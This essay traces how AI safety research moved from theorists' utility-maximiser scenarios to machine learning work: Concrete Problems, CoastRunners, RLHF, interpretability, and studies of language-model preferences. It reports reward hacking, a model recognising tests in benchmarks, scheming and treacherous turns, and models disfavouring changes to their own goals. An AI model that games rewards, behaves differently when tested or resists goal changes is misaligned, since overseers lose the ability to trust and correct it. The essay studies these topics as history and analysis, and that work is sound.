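In June 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gave newcomers a list of problems to work on. Amodei, Christopher Olah and Dan Mané were at Google Brain, John Schulman was at OpenAI, and Steinhardt and Christiano were at universities. They wrote about *accidents*, meaning unintended harmful behaviour that results from poor design. They thought that discussions of superintelligence often became too speculative, and that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents". They looked for problems that researchers could study on existing systems, and illustrated each with an imaginary office-cleaning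 robot.

| Problem | How the cleaning robot could fail |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | It knocks over a vase because that is the fastest way to clean |
| Reward hacking | It earns reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its camera |
| Scalable oversight | It cannot ask about every object, so it throws away a phone along with the sweet wrappers |
| Safe exploration | It tries out new ways of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket |
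| Distribution shift | It learned to clean factory floors and uses the same harsh chemicals in an office |

Side effects and reward hacking occur because designers choose the wrong objective, as they do in the paperclip story. Amodei and colleagues described reward hacking as a more general form of wireheading and cited Bostrom and MIRI. Oversight is a problem when designers know what they want but cannot practically check for it often enough.

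The last two problems can arise even if the objective is right, because the system has learned too little about the world. In one example from Amodei and colleagues, an agent overloads a power grid because it confidently but wrongly estimates that a region is short of electricity. Yudkowsky had set such errors aside in 2013 as no threat to the world, but Amodei and colleagues studied failures whether or not they were that serious.

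Amodei and colleagues' methods were less new than their choice of problems. To prevent side effects, they considered penalizing the robot for any change to its surroundings, but it might then stop other people from changing things. They could instead penalize only differences from what would happen if the robot did nothing, but doing nothing is dangerous when a robot is carrying a heavy box. They also considered penalizing the robot's influence over its surroundings. By one standard measure, a button that cuts off power to a million homes gives very little influence, because it offers only a single yes-or-no choice. This penalty might also lead a robot to break a vase to remove its own option of breaking it later. Soares and colleagues had reasoned about the off switch in much the same way, but Amodei and colleagues also proposed experiments, such as training a speech recognition system on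 clear recordings and testing whether it can tell when noise or an unfamiliar accent makes it unreliable.

In 2017, researchers at DeepMind turned eight safety problems into simple grid games, including one that tested whether an agent would avoid being interrupted. The agent could see its reward but not a second score that measured what the designers wanted. Two standard learning agents became good at collecting reward but did badly on the hidden score in the games where it differed from the reward. The researchers had expected this, since neither agent was designed to pursue anything but reward.

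Researchers kept using the list's examples and terms. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still used the cleaning robot to explain accidents, and by 2026 "reward hacking" was the usual term for chatbots cheating on coding tests. Support for scalable oversight was less steady. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work on it and promised the team 20% of the company's computing power over four years, but disbanded it in May 2024.

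### A boat race and a backflip

Later in 2016, OpenAI came across a real case of reward hacking while testing how well its agents learned to race in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players are supposed to finish the course quickly, but they earn points by hitting targets along the way. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet the agent scored on average 20% more than human players.

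Like the imagined programmers of the paperclip machine, OpenAI's researchers had assumed that a number measured what they wanted. But the boat is an example of a misspecified goal, not of instrumental convergence, because it did not resist shutdown or seek resources outside the game. The researchers also found the failure without looking for it, which makes it harder to dismiss than a scenario invented to prove a point. DeepMind (2020) used the boat to explain how extra rewards meant to guide an agent can change which behaviour scores best. Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025) still used the example, and has students consider what it implies for driverless cars and other uses of AI.

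OpenAI suggested that a small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. Six months later, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed how to train an agent this way. Their method, an early form of RLHF, uses two neural networks. One is the agent, and the other is a *reward model* that predicts which behaviour people will prefer. Three processes run at the same time:

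1. The agent acts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trains it to get more reward from the reward model.
2. A person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one.
3. The training program adjusts the reward model to fit all the choices that people have made so far.

The reward model assigns a reward to each moment of a clip, and R is the total for the whole clip. The model's predicted probability that a person will prefer clip 1 is:

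P(clip 1) = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂))

If R₁ is 2 and R₂ is 1, the predicted chance that the person picks clip 1 is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. If the person picks clip 2, training raises R₂ relative to R₁. Chess ratings work on the same principle, since a difference in rating predicts how often one player will beat the other.

People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did.

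| Task | Comparisons by people | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 per task | Nearly as good as training with the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Better than training with the true reward in a driving game, but never past the first level of Q*bert |
| Backflips by a simulated one-legged robot | 900 | Repeated backflips, learned in under an hour |

People took three to five seconds on average to make each comparison. The researchers estimated that training an agent on one Atari game cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the US minimum wage. The backflip matters most because nobody knew how to write a reward for it.

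The method also produced a version of the CoastRunners problem. When the researchers collected all the feedback at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it kept rallies going endlessly. They concluded that people have to keep giving feedback while the agent learns. To allow for human error, they assumed people choose at random 10% of the time. This assumption accounts for carelessness but not for a bias most people share, such as a liking for flattery.

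The early thinkers had some part in this work. Legg was a co-author, and Christiano and colleagues cited *Superintelligence* among their reasons for doing it. They also acknowledged much earlier research on learning from human ratings. Their main advance was to reduce the amount of human feedback needed enough to make the idea practical for deep learning.

### Prosaic alignment

In an essay of November 2016, Christiano gave a more general argument for working with existing methods. He called an AGI *prosaic* if developers could build it without any fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works, for example by giving known learning algorithms far more computing power. He put the chance of this at more than 10%, which was enough for his argument:

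- The learning algorithms already existed, so researchers could start at once. Most of what they would discover while building such an AI would not change the basic problem.
- Safety research is worth more if advanced AI comes soon, and in that case it is more likely to be prosaic. He guessed that an hour of work was worth perhaps ten times as much if advanced AI arrived within 15 years.
- An AI that did need new ideas would probably still share many techniques with existing systems.
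- If nobody could make a prosaic AI safe, people had to find that out early, because they would then need agreements not to build it.

His example was an organisation run by a reinforcement learning system that maximises profit. The law could restrain it while it was weak, and its shareholders would benefit. A much stronger version could manipulate governments, and nobody knew how to make it serve its owners' real interests.

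Some researchers at MIRI thought that nobody could make a prosaic AI safe without first having a theory of intelligence. Christiano answered that showing a problem has no solution is very hard, because it requires ruling out every possible approach, and that their arguments came nowhere near doing so.

The success of large language models made Christiano's scenario the main one, and from about 2020 technical safety research moved to trained neural networks. Christiano was less accurate about how developers would train them. He expected reinforcement learning, but chatbot developers first train a model to predict text. According to Filan (2021), Christiano earned a doctorate in learning theory, the mathematical study of what programs can learn from data, and later ran OpenAI's language model alignment team. The newcomers therefore included theorists, but they studied systems that learn.

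### Looking inside networks

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Amodei agreed that it was important to understand what happens inside an AI. *Interpretability* researchers try to do this for trained neural networks. In March 2020 Olah and others began publishing *Circuits*, a series of articles that traced how parts of an image recognition network work together. Some of the network's units respond to wheels, others to windows, and these feed into a unit that detects cars. A similar project on language models followed in 2021. One search for interpretability papers found about 34 from 2020 and 657 from 2025.

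By 2026 developers were using these methods to check models before release. In May that year Anthropic published a technique that turns a model's internal activity into readable text. Using it on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found that the model identified the situation as a test in 16% to 26% of benchmark transcripts, but in under 1% of ordinary use. A model that recognizes a test may behave differently in it, which is a problem for anyone who relies on tests alone.

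According to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, Google DeepMind said in late 2025 that it was cutting back some of its work on *mechanistic interpretability*, which aims to explain a network's calculations step by step.

### A count of the change

In July 2026 a LessWrong contributor published a count of 323 events in the history of AI safety between 2005 and June 2026, including papers, grants, laws and the founding of organisations. Foundations and strategy, a category that includes agent foundations and forecasting, fell from 67% of events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026. Technical safety work, such as interpretability and model testing, rose to about 60%.

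The first percentage, 67%, is six of only nine events. In the last period, 6% of the 82 events other than grants is about five. On these figures, work on foundations did not shrink much, and its share fell mainly because other work grew.

The early record also leaves out most of what the early thinkers did. Every event before 2013 is the founding of an organisation, so Omohundro's paper on AI drives and Bostrom's on instrumental convergence do not appear. The compiler collected recent events in far more detail than early ones. At least one date is also doubtful. The count puts MIRI's founding in 2005, when it turned to AI risk, but Yudkowsky and his co-founders set it up in 2000. With the earlier date, MIRI would fall outside the period, and foundations and strategy would make up five of eight events. The count shows a change in the same direction as Burden does, but it is a poor measure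 of the size of that change.

The same project also searched for papers on particular subjects:

| Year | Papers matching an RLHF search | Papers matching a general AI safety search |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 25 | 351 |
| 2023 | 275 | 890 |
| 2025 | 1,777 | 3,813 |

The number of RLHF papers grew about 71-fold in four years, while the number of safety papers grew about 11-fold. Part of the difference comes from the search terms, because the name RLHF was still uncommon in 2021 and the search also covered newer ways of training models on people's preferences. But RLHF had also become a standard part of building chatbots, so many of these papers are about improving a product rather than preventing a catastrophe.

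### New arguments for concern

The reasons people gave for working on AI risk changed along with the research. Tom Adamczewski, then at FHI, compared the old and new arguments in 2019. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom had argued that a badly aligned AI whose abilities jumped suddenly would likely cause an existential catastrophe. Adamczewski pointed out that Bostrom needed the jump to argue that one AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, that a treacherous turn was likely, and that people could not learn by trial and error.

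Christiano and Grace kept the concern about alignment but dropped the assumption that AI capabilities would jump suddenly. They argued that if companies used badly aligned AI systems throughout the economy, human values could gradually lose their influence over the future. Others worried that people would misuse AI, that it would make war between major powers more likely, or that competition would erode what people value. Adamczewski found these arguments less detailed than Bostrom's. Many of them apply to any powerful technology, and the harm they describe would rarely be existential.

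He also asked why people could not correct a misaligned AI while it was still weak. One reader replied that a visible fault may be hard to fix, and that people may keep using a faulty system because it is still useful. The CoastRunners boat was easy to correct because nobody depended on it.

Another reader doubted that the arguments had changed as much as the membership. Some people already thought in 2010 that misuse was the main danger, but the AI risk community did not count them as members. If this reader is right, part of the change came from a wider definition of the field, not from machine learning researchers persuading anyone.

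### "Philosophy" and "Engineering"

In 2022, Steinhardt, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, described the change in standards of evidence by contrasting two approaches, which he called Philosophy and Engineering. Researchers who follow the Philosophy approach think about very advanced systems and accept thought experiments that no current system could carry out. Those who follow the Engineering approach start from problems that existing systems have, or from small ones that seem likely to get worse.

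Both groups worry about AI systems with the wrong objectives, but for different reasons. Engineering researchers point to Facebook's recommendation system, while Philosophy researchers point to the arguments in *Superintelligence*. The groups also disagree about distribution shift. Philosophy researchers expect more data to correct most mistakes that driverless cars make in unfamiliar conditions. They consider the problem serious when people cannot supply the right data even in principle.

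Steinhardt had leaned towards Engineering, though he had more sympathy for Philosophy than most machine learning researchers did. He put their typical sympathy for it at about 0%. Evidence from machine learning changed his mind. Researchers had found that a network could learn its training examples perfectly after 1,000 steps and still fail on almost all new ones. It began to improve on new examples after about 100,000 steps, and by a million it got nearly all of them right. A test at 10,000 steps would have given no sign of the later improvement.

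He listed four such changes, from around 1995, around 2015, 2020 and 2021. He argued that people who predict the future by extending trends should therefore expect trends to break more often, although he admitted that his list probably favoured recent examples. He thought that future systems may fail in ways no current system does, and that thought experiments are one of the few ways to look for such failures. But he also thought that results from current systems carry over to later ones surprisingly well, and that Philosophy researchers underrate those results. He wanted researchers to check their ideas against existing models, human behaviour and thought experiments, because each can mislead when used alone.

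### What the newcomers overlook

Machine learning researchers learn to compare methods by their scores on a shared test. This training favours the study of failures that current systems already show, that happen often enough to count, and that someone can recognize. Christiano and colleagues, for example, hid the true reward from most of their agents and used it afterwards to measure how well their method worked. Nobody has a true reward for advice about divorce or economic policy. A treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well until it can succeed at behaving badly, is harder still to measure because the system would pass the test beforehand.

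*Concrete Problems* shows that researchers with this training can also miss failures of learned models. Its list omits goal misgeneralization and sycophancy. Its section on distribution shift covers models that perform badly in a new situation without detecting the problem, whereas the CoinRun agent performed well but pursued the wrong goal. Steinhardt and Amodei had heard Yudkowsky describe a similar failure in 2013 and found it implausible.

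MIRI's researchers objected instead that methods that work on today's systems may fail on much stronger ones. Christiano proposed building a capable AI in stages, by combining many weak but trustworthy AI systems into a stronger one and repeating the process. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky doubted that many fairly unintelligent agents could together understand something difficult, unless they were in effect running a program that none of them understood. Christiano answered that misalignment has specific causes in how people train and combine systems, so if the weak agents are free of those causes and combining them adds none, the stronger system should be safe. Yudkowsky also doubted that such a complicated scheme would work on the first try. That objection is strongest if there is only one try, so the two were still partly arguing about how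 suddenly AI would become dangerous.

According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano wanted aligned AI systems that could compete with unaligned ones, while MIRI was more willing to settle for an AI with very narrow abilities. MIRI did plan some machine learning research. A comment on *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case* describes it as preparation for a pessimistic scenario in which advanced AI arrives soon and is based on methods not much more principled than deep learning. Christiano saw roughly the same scenario as the natural place to start.

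In 2024 MIRI gave up technical research as its main activity. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), it had become more pessimistic that anyone, including MIRI itself, would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the most advanced AI development for a very long time. Duleba (2024), in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, wrote that MIRI's objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down that development worldwide. Later that year a member of MIRI's communications team, replying to a post by Roko, wrote that MIRI still did some alignment research, "though much less than before", and had started a team on technical questions about governance. In the comments on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, one reader wondered whether staff whom MIRI had probably hired for their technical knowledge would have the skills for policy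 work.

Other critics say that AI safety researchers share too many friends, funders and assumptions. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), describes a field in which many researchers live in the same few cities and depend on the same donors. Many publish online without outside review, partly because even a fast conference takes about three months to publish a paper. But this also means that the first people to judge a result are often those who already agree with it.

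Interpretability is the article's main example of a research fashion. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grant-makers close to them. Language-processing researchers complained that newcomers kept reinventing existing methods because they did not take part in the usual academic conferences. Spam-filter researchers could have made a similar complaint about later work on adversarial examples. Interpretability has since produced useful results, including evidence that Claude could recognize tests, so Hendrycks's criticism applies better to the amount of attention the subject gets than to the subject as a whole.

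Researchers who run experiments can still see what they expect to see. In 2025 a group of researchers compared studies of *scheming*, in which an AI secretly works against its developers, with attempts about 50 years earlier to teach language to apes. They warned that people who already fear rogue AI may read too much into a model's behaviour, as the ape researchers had done with their animals. The group wanted stricter experiments because they took the danger of rogue AI seriously.

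Many of the newcomers also work for companies that sell AI. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff reviewed research before publication, mostly for how it would look, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. Another former OpenAI researcher said that claims about how good AI would become faced a much lower bar than discussion of its downsides.

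## Was it their disciplines, or something else, that set the agenda?

Bostrom and Yudkowsky studied idealized agents, and machine learning researchers later studied trained networks. This fits the idea that people's academic backgrounds determine which failures they notice. But the machine learning researchers also had better machines to study and different funders, so the change alone doesn't prove that academic background caused it.

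A fairer test compares people with different training who looked at the same AI in the same years. If training set the agenda, they should have studied different failures. It would count against the idea if they studied the same ones, or if people with the same training studied different ones.

Training has to mean more than a degree here. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that a field's boundaries affect what its members read, whom they work with, how they judge research and who counts as an expert. Someone can move into another field by changing jobs, without taking another degree.

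### Comparisons that support the idea

While Bostrom and Omohundro were writing about superintelligence in the 2000s, security researchers were measuring attacks on spam filters. Both groups had access to the same technology but studied different failures. The security researchers wanted to stop spam, not prevent extinction, so the groups' different aims explain this just as well as their different training does. Hanson's dispute with Yudkowsky is a better comparison, because both cared about the far future and Hanson drew his objections from the economics of growth.

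In an online discussion of Turner's work on reward, a researcher who studied at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI from 2017 to 2021 recalled that much of the AI risk community wanted to clear up philosophical confusion, often knowing very little about machine learning. According to the researcher, people studied perfectly optimal agents because these are easier to reason about, then slipped into treating them as a description of real systems.

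The same researcher, who had not been in the community between 2010 and 2015, also remembered reasons that had nothing to do with ignorance. For example, the pioneers of reinforcement learning described their own algorithms as maximizers. Many specialists in deep reinforcement learning made the same mistake about reward. Turner cited Yoshua Bengio, a founder of deep learning, who could explain the mathematics but still wrote as if training produces agents that maximize reward. If Turner is right, a background in machine learning did not keep people from making this mistake.

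In *More Is Different for AI*, Steinhardt contrasts "Engineering" and "Philosophy" approaches, which also lead to different predictions. These are styles of reasoning rather than disciplines, and Steinhardt moved towards the Philosophy approach while working in machine learning.

The list of dangers also grew when political scientists and other social scientists joined the field. Burden describes later work on how AI could make nuclear war more likely, for example through better sensors or cyberweapons, and on how it could damage humanity's ability to make decisions together. Burden adds that some of them joined because others had already recognized that some dangers don't come from technical errors, so the new topics may have attracted the new disciplines.

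### Opinion articles in Sweden

In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) examined which academics wrote about which AI risks. They found 318 opinion pieces mentioning AI that Swedish newspapers published between January 2000 and October 2023, of which 74 were really about AI. Three coders, from economics, computer science and political science, divided up the texts and sorted them by their main argument. Eleven concerned long-term risk, meaning hypothetical scenarios or threats to humanity's existence. Thirty-one concerned short-term risk, such as unreliable face recognition by the police, and 32 made no central argument about risk.

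| Academic authors' discipline | Long-term risk | Short-term risk | No risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 0 | 13 | 2 |
| Social science | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Business administration | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Economics | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Philosophy | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Six other disciplines | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Of the table's 53 entries, 14 concern long-term risk. If discipline made no difference, we would expect about four of the 15 computer science entries to concern it (15 × 14/53 ≈ 4). None do, although mathematicians, economists and philosophers wrote such articles, as they had in the early AI risk community.

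The sample is weaker than it looks. One mathematician wrote all four of the long-term pieces from mathematics. The table's 53 entries come from at most 35 articles with an academic author, so it seems to count authors, and an article by several computer scientists would appear several times. Bruinsma and colleagues do not report checking whether the coders would have agreed about the same text. One of the researchers had co-written two of the articles, including one whose title means "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems", though a different coder judged those two.

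Social scientists wrote nothing about long-term risk either, so a lack of technical training is not enough to make people write about extinction. By 2023 the authors could also have read Bostrom, and some may have been taking sides in an existing debate. Outside Sweden, some of the best-known computer scientists did take up the subject. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of deep learning, have both argued that intelligent machines could endanger civilization.

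### What AI experts believe

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people who had taken graduate courses in machine learning or worked in it for at least a year. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name. Those least worried about catastrophe tended to know least about such ideas. Respondents rated several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

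| Statement | Safety researchers | Other academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| People can always turn off AI that behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

The three groups gave similar answers about the failure that Omohundro predicted. They disagreed much more about whether people could stop such a system and how much the danger matters. It therefore seems that people with machine learning experience can accept the early thinkers' best-known failure mode, even if they don't consider it a priority.

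Field invited 1,090 people, and only about a tenth replied. Most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship in Cambridge, and all their average scores are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests only seven of them answered. The link between knowledge and worry could also run in either direction, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

Different forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive don't seem to explain the different agendas. Computer scientists would have had little reason to study its failures if they had thought it was centuries away, but in a 2012–13 poll, every group's median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI fell between 2040 and 2050. The poll, which AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* summarizes, covered four groups, including participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI and some of the most-cited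 AI researchers. Only 31% of the people invited replied, and these figures don't cover what any group expected to go wrong.

### People who do not fit

Omohundro is the clearest exception to the idea that discipline set the agenda, because he had published research on neural networks before he used economics to predict that AI would seek resources and protect itself. Hutter and Legg worked in AI and defined intelligence in terms of an agent that maximizes reward. Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016. Its best-known proposal is still a kind of utility maximizer, one that is uncertain what people want and learns it from their behaviour.

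If any early contact with physics or mathematics counts, few AI researchers could be exceptions, and the hypothesis would be very hard to disprove. Hutter, Legg and Russell would all fit it by that standard, because Hutter has a doctorate in physics, Legg studied mathematics and Russell's first degree was in physics.

Christiano's research changed while he remained a computer scientist. In 2013 he wrote a paper with Yudkowsky and others about how a logical system could assign probabilities to statements about its own truth. By 2017 he was training simulated robots from human feedback. He had better learning algorithms to work with by then, and had decided that advanced AI might come from similar methods. He had also moved to OpenAI, where his colleagues trained neural networks, so his case is stronger evidence against the influence of degrees than against the influence of colleagues.

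Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, argues in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that people who don't build AI every day badly underestimate how often neat theories about it turn out to be wrong. He criticizes the assumption that a model must pursue one narrow goal, because Anthropic's researchers have found that models pick up many humanlike motives from the text they learn from. He still considers dangerous AI a real possibility, but doesn't think anyone can prove it from first principles.

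Amodei trained in physics, as Omohundro and Tegmark did, so his degree does not explain why he disagrees with the early picture of AI risk. His daily work on AI cannot be the whole reason either, because he already found Yudkowsky's example of the smiling faces strange at the 2013 meeting, before his first job in AI. He also runs a company that sells AI, which gives him a reason to reject the claim that disaster is inevitable.

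### Was there anything else to study?

Burden explains that before the late 2010s, language models usually did one job, such as judging whether a review was positive, and did badly at others. Nobody could have used them to study an assistant that flatters its users or plays a villain when asked.

The state of AI also helps explain why the utility maximizer seemed a reasonable model for so long. According to the Berkeley researcher, people thought an optimal agent might resemble a future superintelligence more closely than the weak systems of the day did. The researcher thinks this argument became much less convincing after GPT-2, a language model OpenAI announced in 2019.

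However, better systems did not always lead people to change direction. MIRI turned to mathematics in 2013, after deep neural networks had begun to beat other methods at recognizing images, and its director already thought machine learning was the most likely route to AGI. A shortage of working systems cannot explain that turn, and it does not explain why researchers at MIRI and FHI left the brittleness of spam filters to others.

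### Did an interest in the far future come first?

A fascination with humanity's distant future might lead a student first to philosophy or cosmology and later to AI risk. Training and agenda would then be correlated even if neither caused the other.

Yudkowsky comes closest to a test case, because he was interested in the far future but had no philosophy degree. He reached many of the same conclusions as Bostrom, and he also took up questions in moral philosophy. In 2004 he proposed *coherent extrapolated volition*, the idea that a powerful AI should do what people would agree on if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. No AI system of the time required an answer to that question. Most academic philosophers had the training but never worked on AI risk, so an interest in the far future predicted who would work on it better than a philosophy degree did.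 But Yudkowsky and Bostrom read each other's work, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

The AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres (2024) give a more critical account of this shared interest. They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to improve human beings through technology, and longtermists give great moral weight to the far future. Gebru and Torres draw on the movements' own writings, investigative journalism and histories of eugenics to argue that the movements descend from transhumanism, which twentieth-century eugenicists first developed, and that these ideas drive the race to build AGI (summarized in Jaiswal 2025, *The TESCREAL Bundle*).

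Gebru and Torres argue that the hope of utopia and the fear of extinction come from the same ideology, and that billionaires who share it have provided tens of billions of dollars. They accept that not everyone who works on AGI holds these beliefs. They also argue on engineering grounds, independent of the history, that nobody can design proper safety tests for a system meant to do everything, so developers should build systems with a defined purpose.

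In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan replies that the label treats many different beliefs as one. An effective altruist can worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. Brennan grants that the acronym draws attention to assumptions that people in Silicon Valley rarely state. For example, Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen both expect intelligent beings descended from humanity to spread across the stars. Yet Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research, while Andreessen thinks delaying it would cause deaths. Their shared outlook can explain why both consider superintelligence important, but not why only Yudkowsky made a career of studying how it could go wrong.

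Brennan thinks the real dispute is about facts, because anyone who thinks AI could kill everyone within 30 years will worry about it, whatever their moral theory. This is a convincing account of why people who expect disaster soon worry about AI, but less so of why they focus on some failures over others. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom used a moral theory to rank permanent disasters far above recoverable ones, and someone with the same forecasts but a different theory could have ranked them differently.

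We also cannot tell from the history that Gebru and Torres describe whether the predicted failures are real. Good, for example, arrived at the idea of an intelligence explosion by asking what would happen if machines could design machines, and the politics of the people who later adopted his argument don't affect whether it is sound.

### Did they choose neglected problems on purpose?

MIRI said it looked for problems few others were working on. It had written this down by 2014, before Open Philanthropy's reviewers criticized its research, so it did not invent the explanation afterwards as an excuse. People at MIRI gave the Berkeley researcher a related reason. They thought they would be badly confused about AI in general if they couldn't reason about an ideal agent, so they wanted to solve that problem first.

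Deliberate choice explains MIRI's work on logic and decision theory well, but MIRI cannot have chosen problems only because others neglected them. Hardly anyone was testing small trained programs for goal misgeneralization, and by MIRI's own standard that problem was a good candidate too. MIRI's researchers preferred problems they could state precisely and solve with proofs, a preference that owes something to mathematical training. But MIRI recruited many of its mathematicians after it had settled on mathematics.

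### Donors and online communities

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues (2024) offer a sociological explanation. According to Princeton CITP, the research centre where they worked, they argue that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk merged into an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. The community sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Its members take jobs in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, where they influence how other people think about AI.

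A student might join a reading group on *Superintelligence*, follow the forums' career advice and take a job at an AI company. That student might then study deception by AI systems because the group discusses it, whatever their degree was in.

Some of the community's rules favour people who already share its interests. Transformer reports that researchers join the Alignment Forum, a selective offshoot of LessWrong, by earning the trust of existing members, and that working on alignment professionally is not enough. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine learning venues. Some said they didn't know how to write such papers, and others said everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

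Universities helped create this separation. Krueger told Transformer that until recently most academics dismissed people who worried about extinction as "very fringe". Researchers who were dismissed this way had good reason to build their own forums. Those forums could still have later narrowed the range of topics they studied, so this point adds to Ahmed's account more than it refutes it.

Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf argue that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists restrict what computer scientists can publish. They make this argument in their introduction to the special issue of *First Monday* that included Ahmed's paper, and Hendrix (2024) quotes it in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. If Burrell and Metcalf are right, the failures that machine learning researchers study are not a neutral standard for judging what the early thinkers missed.

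Donors and forums explain the choice of later research topics better than that of early ones. Coefficient Giving alone has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the risks of advanced AI, according to Transformer. In MIRI's early years, a handful of donors could decide whether it survived, but individuals had worked out the main arguments about AI drives and paperclips before large grants existed. Open Philanthropy did not pick MIRI's topics in 2016 either, since it funded MIRI's mathematical work despite its own reviewers' doubts.

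### Which explanation fits which part of the record

| Part of the record | Explanation that fits best | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI as a utility maximizer | A model that economics and AI research shared | Russell and Omohundro used it as readily as Bostrom did |
| Priority for permanent catastrophe | Interest in the far future, with philosophy supplying the argument | Yudkowsky had the interest without the degree |
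| The dispute over a sudden takeover | Discipline | Hanson and Yudkowsky looked at the same AI through different theories |
| MIRI's mathematics from 2013 | Deliberate choice | MIRI chose it while machine learning was improving quickly |
| Little work on failures of chatbots | The state of AI | No system could yet hold a long conversation |
| Few experiments on simple learned systems | Training and priorities together | Such experiments were cheap and already possible |
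| The spread of particular topics after 2015 | Donors, employers and online communities | Money and jobs grew quickly |

The lack of simple experiments is the hardest of these to attribute to one cause. People who had never trained a network were less likely to think of such experiments, and people who expected a superintelligent machine to behave differently from a weak one had little reason to run them. Separating the two causes requires someone from the 2000s who knew how to train networks and also feared extinction, as Omohundro did. He ran no such experiments in his work on AI drives because he thought economic pressure would eventually make the details of a system's design irrelevant, so in his case, at least, a theory about the future mattered more than a lack of skill.

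## Do today's AI systems fail in the ways the early thinkers described?

Omohundro expected capable AI systems to become more consistent until they behaved like utility maximizers, whatever their original design. Nobody could test this in 2007. Researchers can now ask a large language model thousands of questions about its preferences and check whether any utility function fits the answers. They can also give the model a job, let it send emails and run programs, and watch for the self-protection and power-seeking that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted.

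### Consistent preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models on 500 short descriptions of events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed a model two events at a time and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options, which gave them a probability for each pair. They then looked for a utility function that would predict these probabilities, using this formula:

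P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

- μ (mu) is the average utility of an event.
- σ (sigma) measures how much that utility varies from one answer to the next.
- Φ (phi) turns the result into a probability, using the bell curve.

If x has an average utility of 1, y has an average utility of 0, and both have a σ of 1, the number in brackets is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, and the model should pick x about 76% of the time.

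The formula predicted choices more accurately for more capable models. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of events formed a cycle that a money pump could exploit, compared with the 25% that coin flips would produce. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

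Some of the preferences resembled old predictions. Bostrom had expected almost any agent to try to keep its present goals as a means to its ends, and larger models gave lower ratings to futures in which their strong preferences had reversed. Mazeika and colleagues add that this does not show that current models resist such changes. But larger models also gave lower ratings to outcomes in which an AI gained coercive power, which the early thinkers would not have expected.

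The researchers calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell repeated the comparison for 11 countries with two answer scales in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025). GPT-4o again favoured some countries on a four-point scale with no middle option. On a five-point scale that included "No preference", the model chose that answer for every pair of countries.

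The original format allowed only "A" or "B", so a model could not answer that it had no preference. The format therefore assumed Completeness, the axiom that Thornley doubts. But the neutral answers don't prove that GPT-4o is impartial. Mazeika and colleagues had already pointed out that a model may deny a bias when asked about it directly, and developers train chatbots to give diplomatic answers. Neither format shows what the model would do if its actions affected real lives.

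Khan and colleagues also put 180 questions from international opinion surveys to five models. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries in the human data.

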